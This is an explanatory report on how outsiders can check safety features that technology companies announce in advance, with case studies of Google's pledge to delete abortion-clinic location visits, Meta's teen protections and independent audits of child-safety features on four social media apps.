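# Verifying the safety features and commitments that technology companies announce in advance

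## What companies announce, and what it means to check it

Technology companies often announce safety features, rules and commitments before outsiders can observe them working. We call any such measure an announced protection. Examples include a setting for parents, a rule about deleting data, a budget for safety research and a promise to hold back a dangerous product. Checking an announced protection means finding out whether it arrived, for whom and when, and whether it does what the company described.

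In July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company built a dedicated AI system to identify such conversations, and a person reviews each flagged chat before an alert goes out. Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada could get the alerts immediately, and Meta planned to extend them to parents elsewhere by the end of the year. Meta was also building a way to contact emergency services but gave no date for it.

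A parent in Ohio with supervision switched on that evening would have had no way to know whether they would get an alert if their child typed something alarming. A researcher could link two accounts and try a few alarming sentences, and an alert would at least prove that the feature exists. If no alert came, that would prove very little, because the detector might have missed the sentences, a reviewer might have judged them harmless, or the chat might still be waiting for review. The most important figure is the share of worrying conversations that lead to an alert, and only Meta can work it out.

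### Four kinds of promise

The parent alert is a product feature, something a user can switch on, encounter or receive. A rule for handling data is harder to observe. If a company promises to delete certain location records after a few weeks, the deletion happens on its servers, and a user can see at most which records have disappeared from their own account.

Companies also commit resources, such as money, staff or computing power. In August 2026 Meta settled claims over social media addiction with 47 US states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The company said it would invest more in age verification, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Because Meta didn't specify an amount, almost any increase would keep that promise.

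The last kind is the conditional promise, in which a company says it will do Y if a model can do X. AI companies put many of these in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. An outsider may never learn whether the condition was met, since the company usually runs the test that decides it. Years of inaction could mean that no model met the condition, or that one did and the company didn't do what it had promised.

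Much of the difficulty in verifying all four kinds comes from qualifying conditions, wording that limits a promise in a way only the company can check. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the launch post for a version of the chatbot with extra protections, states that parents with linked accounts receive safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations". A parent who receives no notification cannot tell whether there was no emergency or the system missed one. Instagram had earlier introduced an alert for teenagers who repeatedly search for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and CBS News reported that Meta did not specify how many searches would trigger it.

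The conditions on a feature can also change. For *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026) read 352 press releases and help pages from Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In 2021 TikTok described private-by-default accounts for ages 13 to 15. By 2025 it described them for everyone under 18, without mentioning the change. The new rule protects more teenagers, but anyone who tested a 16-year-old's account in between would have needed to know which rule applied that day.

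### From announcement to outcome

A protection has shipped as described if it works as announced and is available to the people named in the announcement by the date given. Each of these conditions can be hard to check. If the company gives no date, for example, there is no deadline to check against. Ma and colleagues found that in 2024 Meta variously used "testing", "planning" and "rolling out" for Nudity Protection, a messaging feature. Meta wrote in one post that the feature was "rolling out globally", but warned on a later help page that it might not be available in the reader's location.

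Announcements can end in several ways. The examples here are invented.

| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Never shipped | A video app promises a bedtime lock for children, and no lock ever appears. |
| Late | A games company promises a spending cap for March and releases it in November. |
| Narrower than announced | A messaging app promises to blur nude images for all under-18s and does so only on one brand of phone. |
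| Shipped but not working | A "block strangers" switch appears in the settings, and strangers' messages still get through. |
| Working | A map service promises to erase hospital visits within a week, and an inspector finds no trace of them on its servers after eight days. |
| Later withdrawn or rewritten | An AI company promises outside tests before every release, then edits the page to read "major releases". |

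Real cases fit these categories poorly. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in October 2025 that parents would get controls over AI characters, the chatbots with invented personalities on Meta's apps. Parents would be able to block single characters or switch off one-on-one chats with all of them, starting "early next year". On 23 January 2026, Meta updated the post to say that it was building a new version of the characters, would suspend teenagers' access to the existing ones worldwide in the coming weeks, and would apply the promised controls to the new version. Engadget corrected its article *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) the same day to clarify that the controls had not yet rolled out.

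Parents who wanted the characters gone were about to get more than Meta had offered, but those who wanted to block one character and keep the others got nothing for the time being. The fair description that day was that the promised feature had not yet shipped and had been replaced for now by something stricter. The next release could change that, so a verdict on an announced protection needs to be dated.

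A feature can also work as announced without making anyone safer. A time limit can take effect every evening while teenagers keep scrolling on another app, a problem that Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) raises in urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. Under the August settlement, an auditor and the states will assess both the implementation and the efficacy of the new features (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Companies' own statements seldom help establish efficacy. Ma and colleagues cite YouTube's claim that a new classifier would remove twice as many predatory comments. The claim came with no baseline, so even the doubled number may be a small fraction of such comments.

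### Four positions from which to check

A black-box test uses only what an ordinary user can see and do, with no access to the company's systems or records. Researchers often run such tests with test accounts, which they create to pose as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. This is the usual method in outside audits of child safety features, and it suits much of the Meta settlement well. A tester with an account and a clock can check the two-hour daily limit that teenagers are to face across Facebook and Instagram, the block from midnight to 6 am, and the prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

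Testers cannot check some other parts of the same settlement. Meta pledged to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but a tester can time only their own reports, and the 90% applies to all of them. Meta's own announcement does not include the figure; the company wrote there that "we'll work to improve our response times". For age checks, a test account registered to a 15-year-old shows what happens to teenagers who tell the truth. To test what happens to those who lie, a researcher has to give an adult birthday and then behave enough like a teenager to convince a system such as OpenAI's, which the company says tracks more than 2,000 signals. If the account stays in adult mode, the system may have failed, or the researcher may not have imitated a teenager well enough. Protections that run in the background are even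 harder to test because, as Ma and colleagues point out, they may have no permanently visible part for a user to find.

A researcher with granted data gets records from the company, either by agreement or because a law requires it. The researcher can use them to study rates, such as how many supervised accounts produced an alert last month, in which countries, and how quickly. But the researcher sees only what the company handed over and can rarely confirm that it is complete. A table of alerts sent also omits any conversation that the detector missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers who share non-public information with outside assessors typically do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that the developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Scientific American reported that the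 Meta settlement provides for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. Its researchers' ability to check any particular feature would depend on the data they get.

A third-party audit can go further, because an independent body receives non-public information and tests the company's claims against it. For the chatbot alerts, an auditor could read a random sample of teenagers' chats that the detector did not flag and estimate how many it should have caught, an estimate that test accounts cannot supply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to examine the inner workings of models, records of how the company allocates computing power, and governance records, and to interview staff. They also propose assurance levels, grades showing how much an audit's conclusion rests on independent evidence and how much on the company's word. They judge the top two of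 their four levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

Everyone else has to trust the auditor, usually on the basis of a summary. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the settlement will give the auditor access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, but not to legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will get summaries. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says the auditing will last five years, while Meta says most of the terms last ten. For about half of that time, then, outsiders may again have to rely on test accounts and whatever the states can find out for themselves.

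Unlike auditors, regulators and courts can demand internal documents, question staff under oath and impose penalties. These powers can reveal what a company knew when it made a claim, but they can't produce measurements that the company never took. Washington, D.C.'s attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said that Meta had called its products safe although its own internal research confirmed that they were addictive and harmful, News From The States reported. That is one side's accusation, and with a settlement, no court has to rule on it. Legal cases are also slow and cover only the claims in dispute.

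### Why nobody knows the overall rate

No figure exists for the share of announced protections that ship as described. The first obstacle to producing one is that nobody keeps a full list of announcements. Ma and colleagues had to build a list by hand for what they believe is the first study to identify what the most popular social media platforms claim to offer young people. They started from 1,952 press releases and 376 help and safety pages, kept the 271 that dealt with technical safety features for young people, and followed links from those, which brought the total to 352. Many help pages had no date, so they estimated one from the Internet Archive's earliest saved copy. The list covers four platforms through the end of 2024, but they did not assess whether each feature existed or worked.

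Commitments are hard to count even when they are listed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break eight loosely worded pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They gave a zero wherever they found insufficient public documentation from the company, so a zero may mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but didn't adequately document it in public. Repeated promises also make counting harder. EPIC notes that many of the settlement's requirements overlap with what Meta already claimed to offer, which raises the question of whether a protection announced twice counts as one promise or two.

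The failure rate among tested features can be higher than the rate among all announced features, because testers have limited time and tend to pick features they already doubt. Suppose a company announces 100 features, of which 80 work and 20 do not. If testers examine half of the faulty features and an eighth of the working ones, they test ten of each and correctly report that half of the tested features failed, although the true failure rate is 20%. In general, if a share *f* of features is faulty, and testers examine faulty features with probability *a* and working ones with probability *b*, the failure rate among tested features is *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*). This equals *f* only when *a* and *b* are the same (or when *f* is 0 or 1), and nobody has measured either probability.

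Tests can also understate how often announced features fail. Features that never shipped can't be tested, and black-box testing mostly misses features that users can't see working, so some of the worst failures may never enter the sample. A failure rate is therefore good evidence only about the features that were tested.

### Why companies announce early, and why plans change

A company can get credit for an announcement months before the product has to work. Ortutay (2026), of the Associated Press, noted that Instagram announced its search alerts while Meta was in the middle of two trials. Mosseri had arrived in court to testify about two weeks earlier. The timing doesn't establish a motive, since a company constantly in litigation will make most of its announcements during a trial, but the incentive is clear. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant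 action while a company changes nothing. Ma and colleagues compare safety publicity on social media with the tobacco industry's use of words like "light", and mention a Kentucky lawsuit alleging that TikTok designed its screen-time controls mainly for public relations.

Early notice also helps the public. Parents can prepare, and critics can object while a design is still easy to change. A published date lets outsiders hold the company to its schedule. If a company announced nothing until launch day, outsiders could not check its plans or whether it was on time.

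Plans also change for good reasons. A detector may raise too many false alarms in testing, or work in English but fail in Korean. Mosseri and Wang said they would start in English in four countries because changes that affect billions of users need care. Companies can also have good reasons to withhold information. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may keep a company from describing how it protects its models, and that it may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with governments or other firms.

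Outsiders can't always tell whether a company's stated reason is the real one or just a convenient one. Meta said its January 2026 pause was due to the new version of the characters it was building. According to Engadget, the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general had by then opened investigations into Meta and other companies, a trial in New Mexico was due to start within weeks, and Meta's lawyers were trying to keep testimony about its chatbots out of that trial. The new version may have been the whole reason, or legal caution may have played a part. An auditor with access to the planning records, or a court that demanded them, might be able to tell.

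## Google's promise to delete visits to abortion clinics

On 1 July 2022, a week after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, Google promised to delete records of visits to abortion clinics. The records were in Location History, an optional log of where a user's phone has been, and prosecutors in states that banned abortion could demand them from Google. Google's *Protecting people's privacy on health topics* (2022) lists abortion clinics among "particularly personal" places, along with fertility centers, domestic violence shelters and addiction treatment facilities. Google wrote that "if our systems identify that someone has visited one of these places", then "we will delete these entries from Location History soon after they visit". The change would take effect "in the coming weeks".

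Google did not define "soon", give a start date or explain how its systems would identify a visit. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns on technology companies' use of data, wrote to Google to ask for these details. After months without an answer, it ran its own test.

### How Google recorded a visit

Google had visits to delete only for people who had turned on Location History. Roughly a third of active users had it on in 2019, according to *Declaration of Marlo McGriff* (McGriff, 2020), a sworn statement by the Google manager who ran the product. Their phones combined GPS with signals from nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers to log a position about every two minutes, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

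Google stored these positions on its own servers. Each position had a radius in meters, which Google tried to set so that the phone would be within that distance of the position about 68% of the time. Software then combined the positions into visits to places and paths between them, and showed these to the user in a feature called Timeline.

A trip to a clinic could therefore leave three traces: the raw positions, the visit and the path. Google promised to delete "entries", which could mean the visit alone or all three. And if the software mistakenly places the phone in the café next door, there will be no clinic visit to delete, but the path on the map will still end a few steps from the clinic.

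When a user asks Google Maps for directions to a clinic, Google also saves a record in Web & App Activity, a separate setting with its own database of searches and other activity. The setting is on by default and keeps records for 18 months, according to EPIC and Accountable Tech's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2024). Google's promise named only Location History, so Google could keep a search for an abortion clinic in the user's account without breaking it. Google disclosed on its help pages, but not in the announcement, that some location data might remain in Web & App Activity. The promise changed nothing for most users, because they had Location History off.

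### What the testers found

Accountable Tech's *Post-Roe, Google’s Data Collection and Policies Could Endanger Those Seeking Abortions* (2022) describes two experiments with new Android phones and new test accounts. In August 2022, a staff member traveled from Cleveland to Pittsburgh and used Google Maps to get from her hotel to a Planned Parenthood clinic. She had accepted the default settings, so Location History was off. More than 30 days later, her search for the clinic was still in Web & App Activity. Keeping that search is a real privacy risk, but Google's promise never covered searches, so the trip did not test it.

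In a second experiment, in October, the group switched Location History on and drove to two Planned Parenthood clinics in Los Angeles. Both trips were still in the account when the group published its report in November. Neither record gave a clinic's exact address. Timeline showed one trip ending at a business next door, and Google suggested Planned Parenthood as a place the user might have been.

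On 24 March 2023, Accountable Tech took two iPhones and an Android phone to a clinic in Washington, D.C. The group's *Despite Promises, Google Continues to Track and Retain Location Data* (2023) reports that Google still held the searches and detailed location history from the trip almost three weeks later. In an email to supporters, the group compared the trip to dropping off a friend, so the stop may have been too short for Google's software to count as a visit.

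The Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler ran a larger test, which the paper published on 9 May 2023. Fowler visited a dozen abortion clinics, medical centers and fertility specialists in California, and a colleague visited two more sites in Florida, according to Candid.Technology's *Google allegedly doesn’t delete your sensitive location data*. Google kept data from nearly half of the visits, in some cases with the institution's name. Fowler varied the length of the visits, took photos at some places and sometimes tapped an "I'm here" button in Google Maps, but found no pattern in what Google deleted. Google had shipped some form of deletion, though, and it sometimes worked quickly. After Fowler spent 15 minutes in the parking lots of two clinics south of San Francisco, both visits disappeared within 24 hours.

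Accountable Tech repeated its experiment that fall with partners in Pennsylvania, Texas, Nevada, Florida, New York, Georgia and North Carolina. It published the results in January 2024 in *As Google Rolls Out New Privacy Commitments*. Google kept the route for four of eight visits to Planned Parenthood clinics, though without the clinic's name, and kept the search records for all eight.

### How much eight visits can show

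Four failures in eight visits suggest a failure rate of 50%, but a sample this small leaves a wide margin. For a share *p̂* of failures in *n* visits, one common 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p̂* = 0.5 and *n* = 8, the interval is about 22% to 78%, so Google may have been keeping the route for anywhere from about one in five clinic visits to more than three in four. The Post's larger sample narrows this range only a little. If "nearly half" means six of 14 visits, the interval is 21% to 67%. Some of those visits were also to hospitals, which Google later said its rule did not cover.

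Accountable Tech called its 50% an improvement on its initial research but gave no earlier rate. A fall from 60% to 50% would not be evidence of improvement with so few trips, because 60% is well inside the interval. A tester would need nearly 400 visits in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Google kept the routes from both Los Angeles trips in 2022, but that doesn't establish an improvement either. The two rounds together include ten trips with Location History on, and Google kept the route from six. If nothing had changed between the rounds, the chance that both earlier trips would be among those six is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three.

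Testers can also work out in advance how many visits they need to catch a fault at all. If each visit fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* visits all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a fault, a tester needs five trips if it affects half of all visits, 29 if it affects 10%, and 299 if it affects 1%. The small tests were therefore well suited to revealing a large failure but could not have confirmed that the feature worked. Eight visits without a failure would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%.

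The formula also assumes independent visits, which are hard to arrange. The three phones in Washington made the same trip to the same building, so they were closer to one trial than three. If Google's map misplaces a clinic, every visit there may fail, and a tester who keeps returning will learn little about other clinics.

### What the condition does to the evidence

Google rejected the January 2024 findings. Malwarebytes' *Google failing to scrub abortion access in location history, study claims* (2024) reports that McGriff, by then director of product for Google Maps, told The Guardian that the company was deleting particularly personal places "if these places are identified by our systems". When the newspaper shared examples from the study, McGriff said Google's systems had not detected a visit to Planned Parenthood and so had not deleted the route.

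Suppose Google's systems identify a share *d* of clinic visits, and Google deletes a share *q* of those. A tester sees only the share of all visits that Google keeps, which is 1 − *dq*. Google promised in effect that *q* is 100%, but promised nothing about *d*. If Google keeps half of all visits, it may be identifying only half and deleting all of those, as promised, or identifying all of them and deleting only half, which would break the promise. More test visits would measure *dq* more precisely but would not show which of these is happening.

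The routes in the January 2024 round are therefore consistent with the promise as Google worded it, but not with what many readers took it to mean. Politico, CNBC and The New York Times all ran headlines saying that Google would delete location data about abortion clinic visits, without mentioning that Google had to detect a visit first. Someone who relied on those headlines had a false sense of security, even if Google deleted every visit it identified.

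If the route stayed because Google's systems missed the visit, as McGriff said, then Google should delete the route when they detect a visit, and it can't also argue that "entries" never included routes. Accountable Tech wrote that Google had "scrubbed" the clinic's name from the four maps. If the name appeared and was then removed, the systems had recognized the clinic and Google kept the route anyway, but McGriff's explanation holds if the name never appeared. Hourly screenshots of Timeline after a visit could have shown whether the name was ever there.

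The Post's test comes closer to showing that Google broke its promise. Location History still included a Planned Parenthood clinic and two nearby hospitals a week after Fowler's visits, according to EPIC and Accountable Tech. Google can hardly say that its systems failed to identify a clinic when Timeline names it as the place visited.

Three days after the Post's article, however, Google added a note to its announcement with limits that the original had lacked. Location estimates could be wrong indoors, underground or in dense areas. Visits to general-purpose facilities such as hospitals might not be deleted. Nor might visits that users had added or confirmed themselves, although Google planned to stop prompting people to confirm visits to sensitive places. (The complaint mistakenly says that Google promised to prompt them.) Google broke its promise about Fowler's visit to the named clinic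 unless he tapped "I'm here" there, in which case the new exception would cover the visit.

Google called the note a clarification and left the original text beneath it, so anyone can compare the two. But readers who had understood "medical facilities" to include hospitals could learn of the hospital exception only ten months later.

Outsiders can check part of the process Google uses to identify a clinic visit. Google has to have the clinic on its list of sensitive places and then match the phone to it. According to a Google help page, users can check whether a place is on the list by opening it in Google Maps and looking for a message that visits there are automatically deleted. A tester could look up every clinic in a directory this way and count the missing ones without visiting any of them.

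The matching is harder to check, but testers could visit ordinary shops beside the clinics for comparison and record how often Timeline names them correctly. If Timeline named 90% of the shops correctly while Google kept half of the clinic visits, poor detection would be unlikely to explain why those visits weren't deleted. Accountable Tech's published designs don't include this comparison.

### Moving the records onto phones

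In December 2023 Google announced a different kind of protection. It would store Location History on each user's device and encrypt any backup the user chose to keep on its servers. It also cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. Geoghegan (2024) pointed out in *Google's Location Data Policy Update* that Google again gave no date. Google (2026) stated in a brief to the Supreme Court that by July 2025, about 19 months after the announcement, it had deleted all the Location History on its servers or moved it to users' devices.

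While Google held everyone's location records in one place, police could use a geofence warrant, an order to hand over data on every phone near a certain place at a certain time. Google received more than 11,000 of these warrants in 2020. A warrant covering a clinic could have produced a list of patients and the people who drove them there. Google now says it cannot answer such warrants with Location History data because it no longer has the data.

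Patients now depend on Google having no readable copy of any visit, rather than on Google recognizing each sensitive visit and deleting it in time. If the software mistakes a clinic for a café, the error no longer affects what Google can hand over when served with a warrant.

The new claim is also easier to check, at least in part. Security researchers can study what the app sends from a phone, although they can't search Google's servers for old copies. Police have a strong reason to keep requesting the data, and if one geofence warrant returned new Location History data, it would show that Google had misinformed the U.S. Supreme Court. For now, the evidence for the claim is largely Google's own statement, and the Court was careful to write that Google "represents" that it can no longer respond to such warrants.

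On-device storage does little to protect users from someone who has their phone. An abusive partner who can unlock it may be able to open Timeline, so the original promise to delete clinic visits still matters in that case. The change also doesn't cover searches. Geoghegan notes that police can ask Google to identify everyone who searched for a particular address, and that phone carriers hold their own location records.

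### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

In January 2024, EPIC (2024) and Accountable Tech asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive claims by companies, to investigate Google. They argued that the company had misled users and violated a 2011 order that forbids it from misrepresenting how it protects personal information. They asked for civil penalties and an order making Google give up the clinic records it had kept.

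The complaint does not appear to have led to any public action. *Google's location data privacy failures draw a €403 million fine* (Bradbury, 2026) lists settlements with Arizona, Texas, Washington State, the District of Columbia and a group of 40 states, and a jury award, but no FTC case. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency may have investigated and dropped the matter. It has acted on similar data elsewhere, barring a data company from selling information collected when people visited hospitals, dialysis clinics or abortion clinics, according to *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026).

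The main dispute behind the settlements on Bradbury's list predates the clinic promise, but it also involved the gap between Google's two databases. Google had told users that turning off Location History would stop the tracking, but Web & App Activity kept saving some locations, as the Associated Press reported in 2018. Ireland's privacy regulator opened a formal inquiry into Google's handling of location data in 2020 and imposed the €403 million fine in September 2026.

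An equally slow investigation of the clinic promise would also lack the old location records, which Google has since deleted from its servers or moved to users' phones. Unless Google measured at the time what share of clinic visits its systems identified, nobody may be able to work it out now.

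## Child safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube

Researchers have worked through social media companies' own announcements and tested dozens of child safety features, whereas the tests of Google's promise covered one feature and about two dozen visits. They published an audit of Instagram in September 2025 and one of Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in June 2026. In each audit, fewer than half of the features passed. The two audits come closest to measuring how often announced features work, but they exclude features that researchers could not test from their own accounts.

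### The 2025 audit of Instagram

Fairplay and two other campaign groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University (NYU) and Northeastern University. They started from a page on Meta's website that listed 53 safety tools and features, but the entries were press releases. Some announced changes to older tools, and others described tools that Meta had since dropped, with no note on the page that they were gone.

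The team set aside four entries that had little to do with safety. It left out two more because testing them would have required uploading harmful content, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. For each of the other 47, the researchers wrote a scenario specifying when the feature should activate and what it should do. Béjar ran a first round of tests in March 2025, and Cybersecurity for Democracy worked with him on a second in June and July. The testers posed as teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or other teenagers trying to reach a child. They kept Instagram's default settings on the teenage accounts and tested them right after setup and again two weeks later.

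Each feature got one of three grades:

- Green meant that the feature worked as described and that Instagram switched it on by default or offered it unprompted. Eight features (17%) got this grade.
- Yellow meant that it worked with a serious limitation. For example, users might have to find it and switch it on, or it might reduce a harm without preventing it. Nine features (19%) were yellow.
- Red meant that the feature was gone, or that a tester could get around it with less than three minutes of effort. Thirty features (64%) were red.

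Nine of the red features never activated and appeared to be discontinued. The testers could easily get around another 20, which leaves one red feature unexplained. Horwitz of Reuters reported that the features that worked included a quiet mode that mutes notifications at night and a requirement that parents approve changes to a child's settings.

Meta appears to have fixed one of the most serious failures. It had said that adults could not message teenagers who did not follow them, but testers were able to send such messages in March 2025. The block worked when researchers tried it again for the 2026 audit, but Fairplay and its partners saw no sign that Meta had closed the conversations adults had been able to start before the fix.

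### The 2026 audit of four platforms

The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of NYU and Northeastern, published *Broken, Buried, or Missing* on 29 June 2026. Its researchers collected features from press releases and safety pages and tested 86 of them on iPhones and Android phones between December 2025 and June 2026. They posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17, as adults over 25 and, on TikTok, as one child under 13. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it, according to the center's own summary (Social Science Research Council, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*).

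Thirty-five features passed and 51 failed. The researchers classed nine of the failures as missing because they could not trigger the features at all. They classed 34 as broken, meaning the feature existed but did not protect as advertised or was trivially easy to get around. Twelve of those 34 were also buried, meaning they were too hard for a child to find or set up. The remaining eight failures worked but were buried.

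The counts for each platform come from a Hungarian article about the audit, *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (Horváth, 2026).

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All four | 86 | 51 | 59% |

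These counts add up to 51 and match the percentages in Duffy's CNN story, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. A graph in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* shows 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, which would make the total 50.

The table does not reliably show which app is safest. It includes only 11 Snapchat features, so a different verdict on one of them would change Snapchat's failure rate by nine percentage points. The audit also gave a minor reminder the same weight as a block on messages from strangers.

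Instagram's pass rate rose from 17% (8 of 47) in the 2025 audit to 34% (10 of 29) in the 2026 audit, but the two audits used different lists of features, so they can't show whether Instagram improved. In 2025 the researchers counted entries on Meta's page, including tools for parents. In 2026 they left out everything that needs a linked parent's account.

### The warning before a hurtful comment

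Instagram advertises a prompt that asks users to reconsider before they post something hurtful. In 2025 a tester used one teen account to send another an abusive message urging suicide, and no warning appeared. Horwitz reported that Instagram's anti-bullying filters failed to react even to harassing phrases that Meta had used in a press release promoting the filters. In 2026 the researchers tried curse words and "no body likes you" in comments between teen accounts. They again saw no prompt and classed the feature as missing.

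Instagram replied that it did not design the prompt to appear when the two users follow each other. If the test accounts followed each other, the 2026 result is not evidence of whether the prompt works between other users. A tester could check this by repeating the comment from an account that the other teenager does not follow.

Even if Instagram is right, the exception for people who follow each other is large. Teen accounts are private by default, so only followers can comment on a teenager's posts. On a private account, the prompt can appear only when the teenager doesn't follow the commenter back. Two classmates who follow each other could repeatedly post insults on each other's accounts without seeing it.

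Meta also disputed the verdict on Hidden Words, a filter for offensive language. The company said it never intended the tool to filter all messages, only message requests, according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta's description of Teen Accounts supports this, since the company promised there to filter "teens' comments and DM requests". But that promise also covers comments, and Meta's reply does not address the abusive comment that testers posted and Instagram neither hid nor flagged.

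On all four apps, every feature meant to govern how young users treat one another failed in the 2026 audit.

### Blocked searches and misspelled words

All four companies say they block searches for dangerous content and direct young users to support. Testers got past the block on TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram by changing the search slightly, for example to "eating disorser", according to *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

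A list that blocks only exact phrases will always miss some variants. "Eating disorder" has 14 letters, and replacing any one of them with another letter gives 350 misspellings, not counting versions that drop a letter or the space. In 2025, Reuters found restricted content on Instagram by removing the space from a blocked phrase. Software that tolerates one wrong letter would catch most of these variants. It would not catch code words that look like ordinary names, and a company that blocked those would also block many harmless searches.

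Search suggestions on Instagram and TikTok made the problem worse. When a tester began typing a blocked phrase, Instagram's autocomplete offered deliberate misspellings of it. TikTok suggested phrases from pro-anorexia communities to a teen account that had searched for such material. In late June, after the researchers had told TikTok about this, a Times reporter found that the suggestions were gone but that a few searches about dieting still filled the account's page with posts that glorified not eating.

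Internal documents revealed what Meta's safety staff knew, which test accounts could not show. Horwitz saw documents in which staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Staff also acknowledged that Meta was slow to update a block on search terms used by potential child predators. Meta was promoting its teen safety features at the time. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said in September 2025 that the company had since dealt with the search problem by combining a newly automated system with human input. The misspellings that worked in the 2026 audit suggest that the fix did not reach every blocked term.

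YouTube's restrictions on search results passed testing, which shows that search filters can work. Its support screen failed because a child could dismiss it and continue. YouTube says that a teenager who dismisses the screen will still see only content rated safe for their age.

### Why defaults and removed functions did better

Instagram makes a teenager's new account private, so only followers the teenager approves can see the posts. This default passed testing in 2026. The teenager doesn't have to find a setting or make a decision, and Instagram doesn't have to judge any message or image. A tester can easily check the feature by registering as a 15-year-old, posting a photo and looking for it from a stranger's account.

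TikTok's version for children under 13 also passed. It has no search or messaging, and children can only watch videos. According to Duffy, TikTok automatically puts anyone who signs up with an under-13 birthday into this version, and the child can't try again on the same device with an older birthday.

Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led the research, concludes from these cases that companies should make the safest experience the default and, for the youngest users, should remove risky services instead of adding safeguards to them. A filter has to judge every message correctly, and people can keep trying to get past it, but an app without messaging doesn't need a filter.

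Optional tools have a different weakness, because they rely on the teenager they are meant to restrain. Only about a third of the tools against compulsive use passed. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all let a teenager dismiss the reminder to take a break, although TikTok imposes a five-second wait, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. YouTube's limit on short videos included a link to the page where the teenager could change it.

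The scoring favored features that were on by default. These could not fail for being hard to find, and in 2025 a tool that users had to switch on themselves could not be rated green. But only eight of the 51 failures in 2026 were tools that failed only because they were hard to find, so the poor record of filters mostly reflects how they performed.

A default setting can also pass a test and still protect children less than parents might assume. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) examined the same under-13 version of TikTok and found that 83% of the videos on its main page were not child-directed under the standards of US children's privacy law, and that some were inappropriate. A video made for adults can be harmless to a child, and TikTok may have changed the selection since. Still, the researchers worry that the shortage of child-directed videos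 will give children a reason to use the regular app instead, where they can search and send messages if they enter a false birthday.

Instagram's private accounts also have gaps. The app still suggested unknown men to teen accounts as connections. If a teenager messages an adult first, the adult can reply without restriction, even if the teenager doesn't follow them. Meta says this is intended, because messaging first shows that the teenager wants to connect. The rule is defensible when a teenager messages a football coach, but someone grooming a child would also try to get the child to write first.

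### The companies' replies

Meta called the 2026 audit "fundamentally flawed" and said that in the vast majority of cases the researchers had misrepresented its features or given no evidence. Its objection about warning screens is sound. The researchers never saw a warning screen over sensitive content, but their feeds may have contained no such content. A feature that appears only under certain conditions can seem missing even when it works. The press has made mistakes too. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* at first implied that an Instagram feature was failing to prevent contact between teenagers and adults. Engadget removed the passage the same day because the researchers had found that the feature worked as intended.

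Meta's most important claim is that young people with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the features fail, since one or two good default settings might produce the whole effect. But Meta's statement included no figures, although the company has the data to support the claim and could publish them. Meta had made almost the same claim in reply to the 2025 audit.

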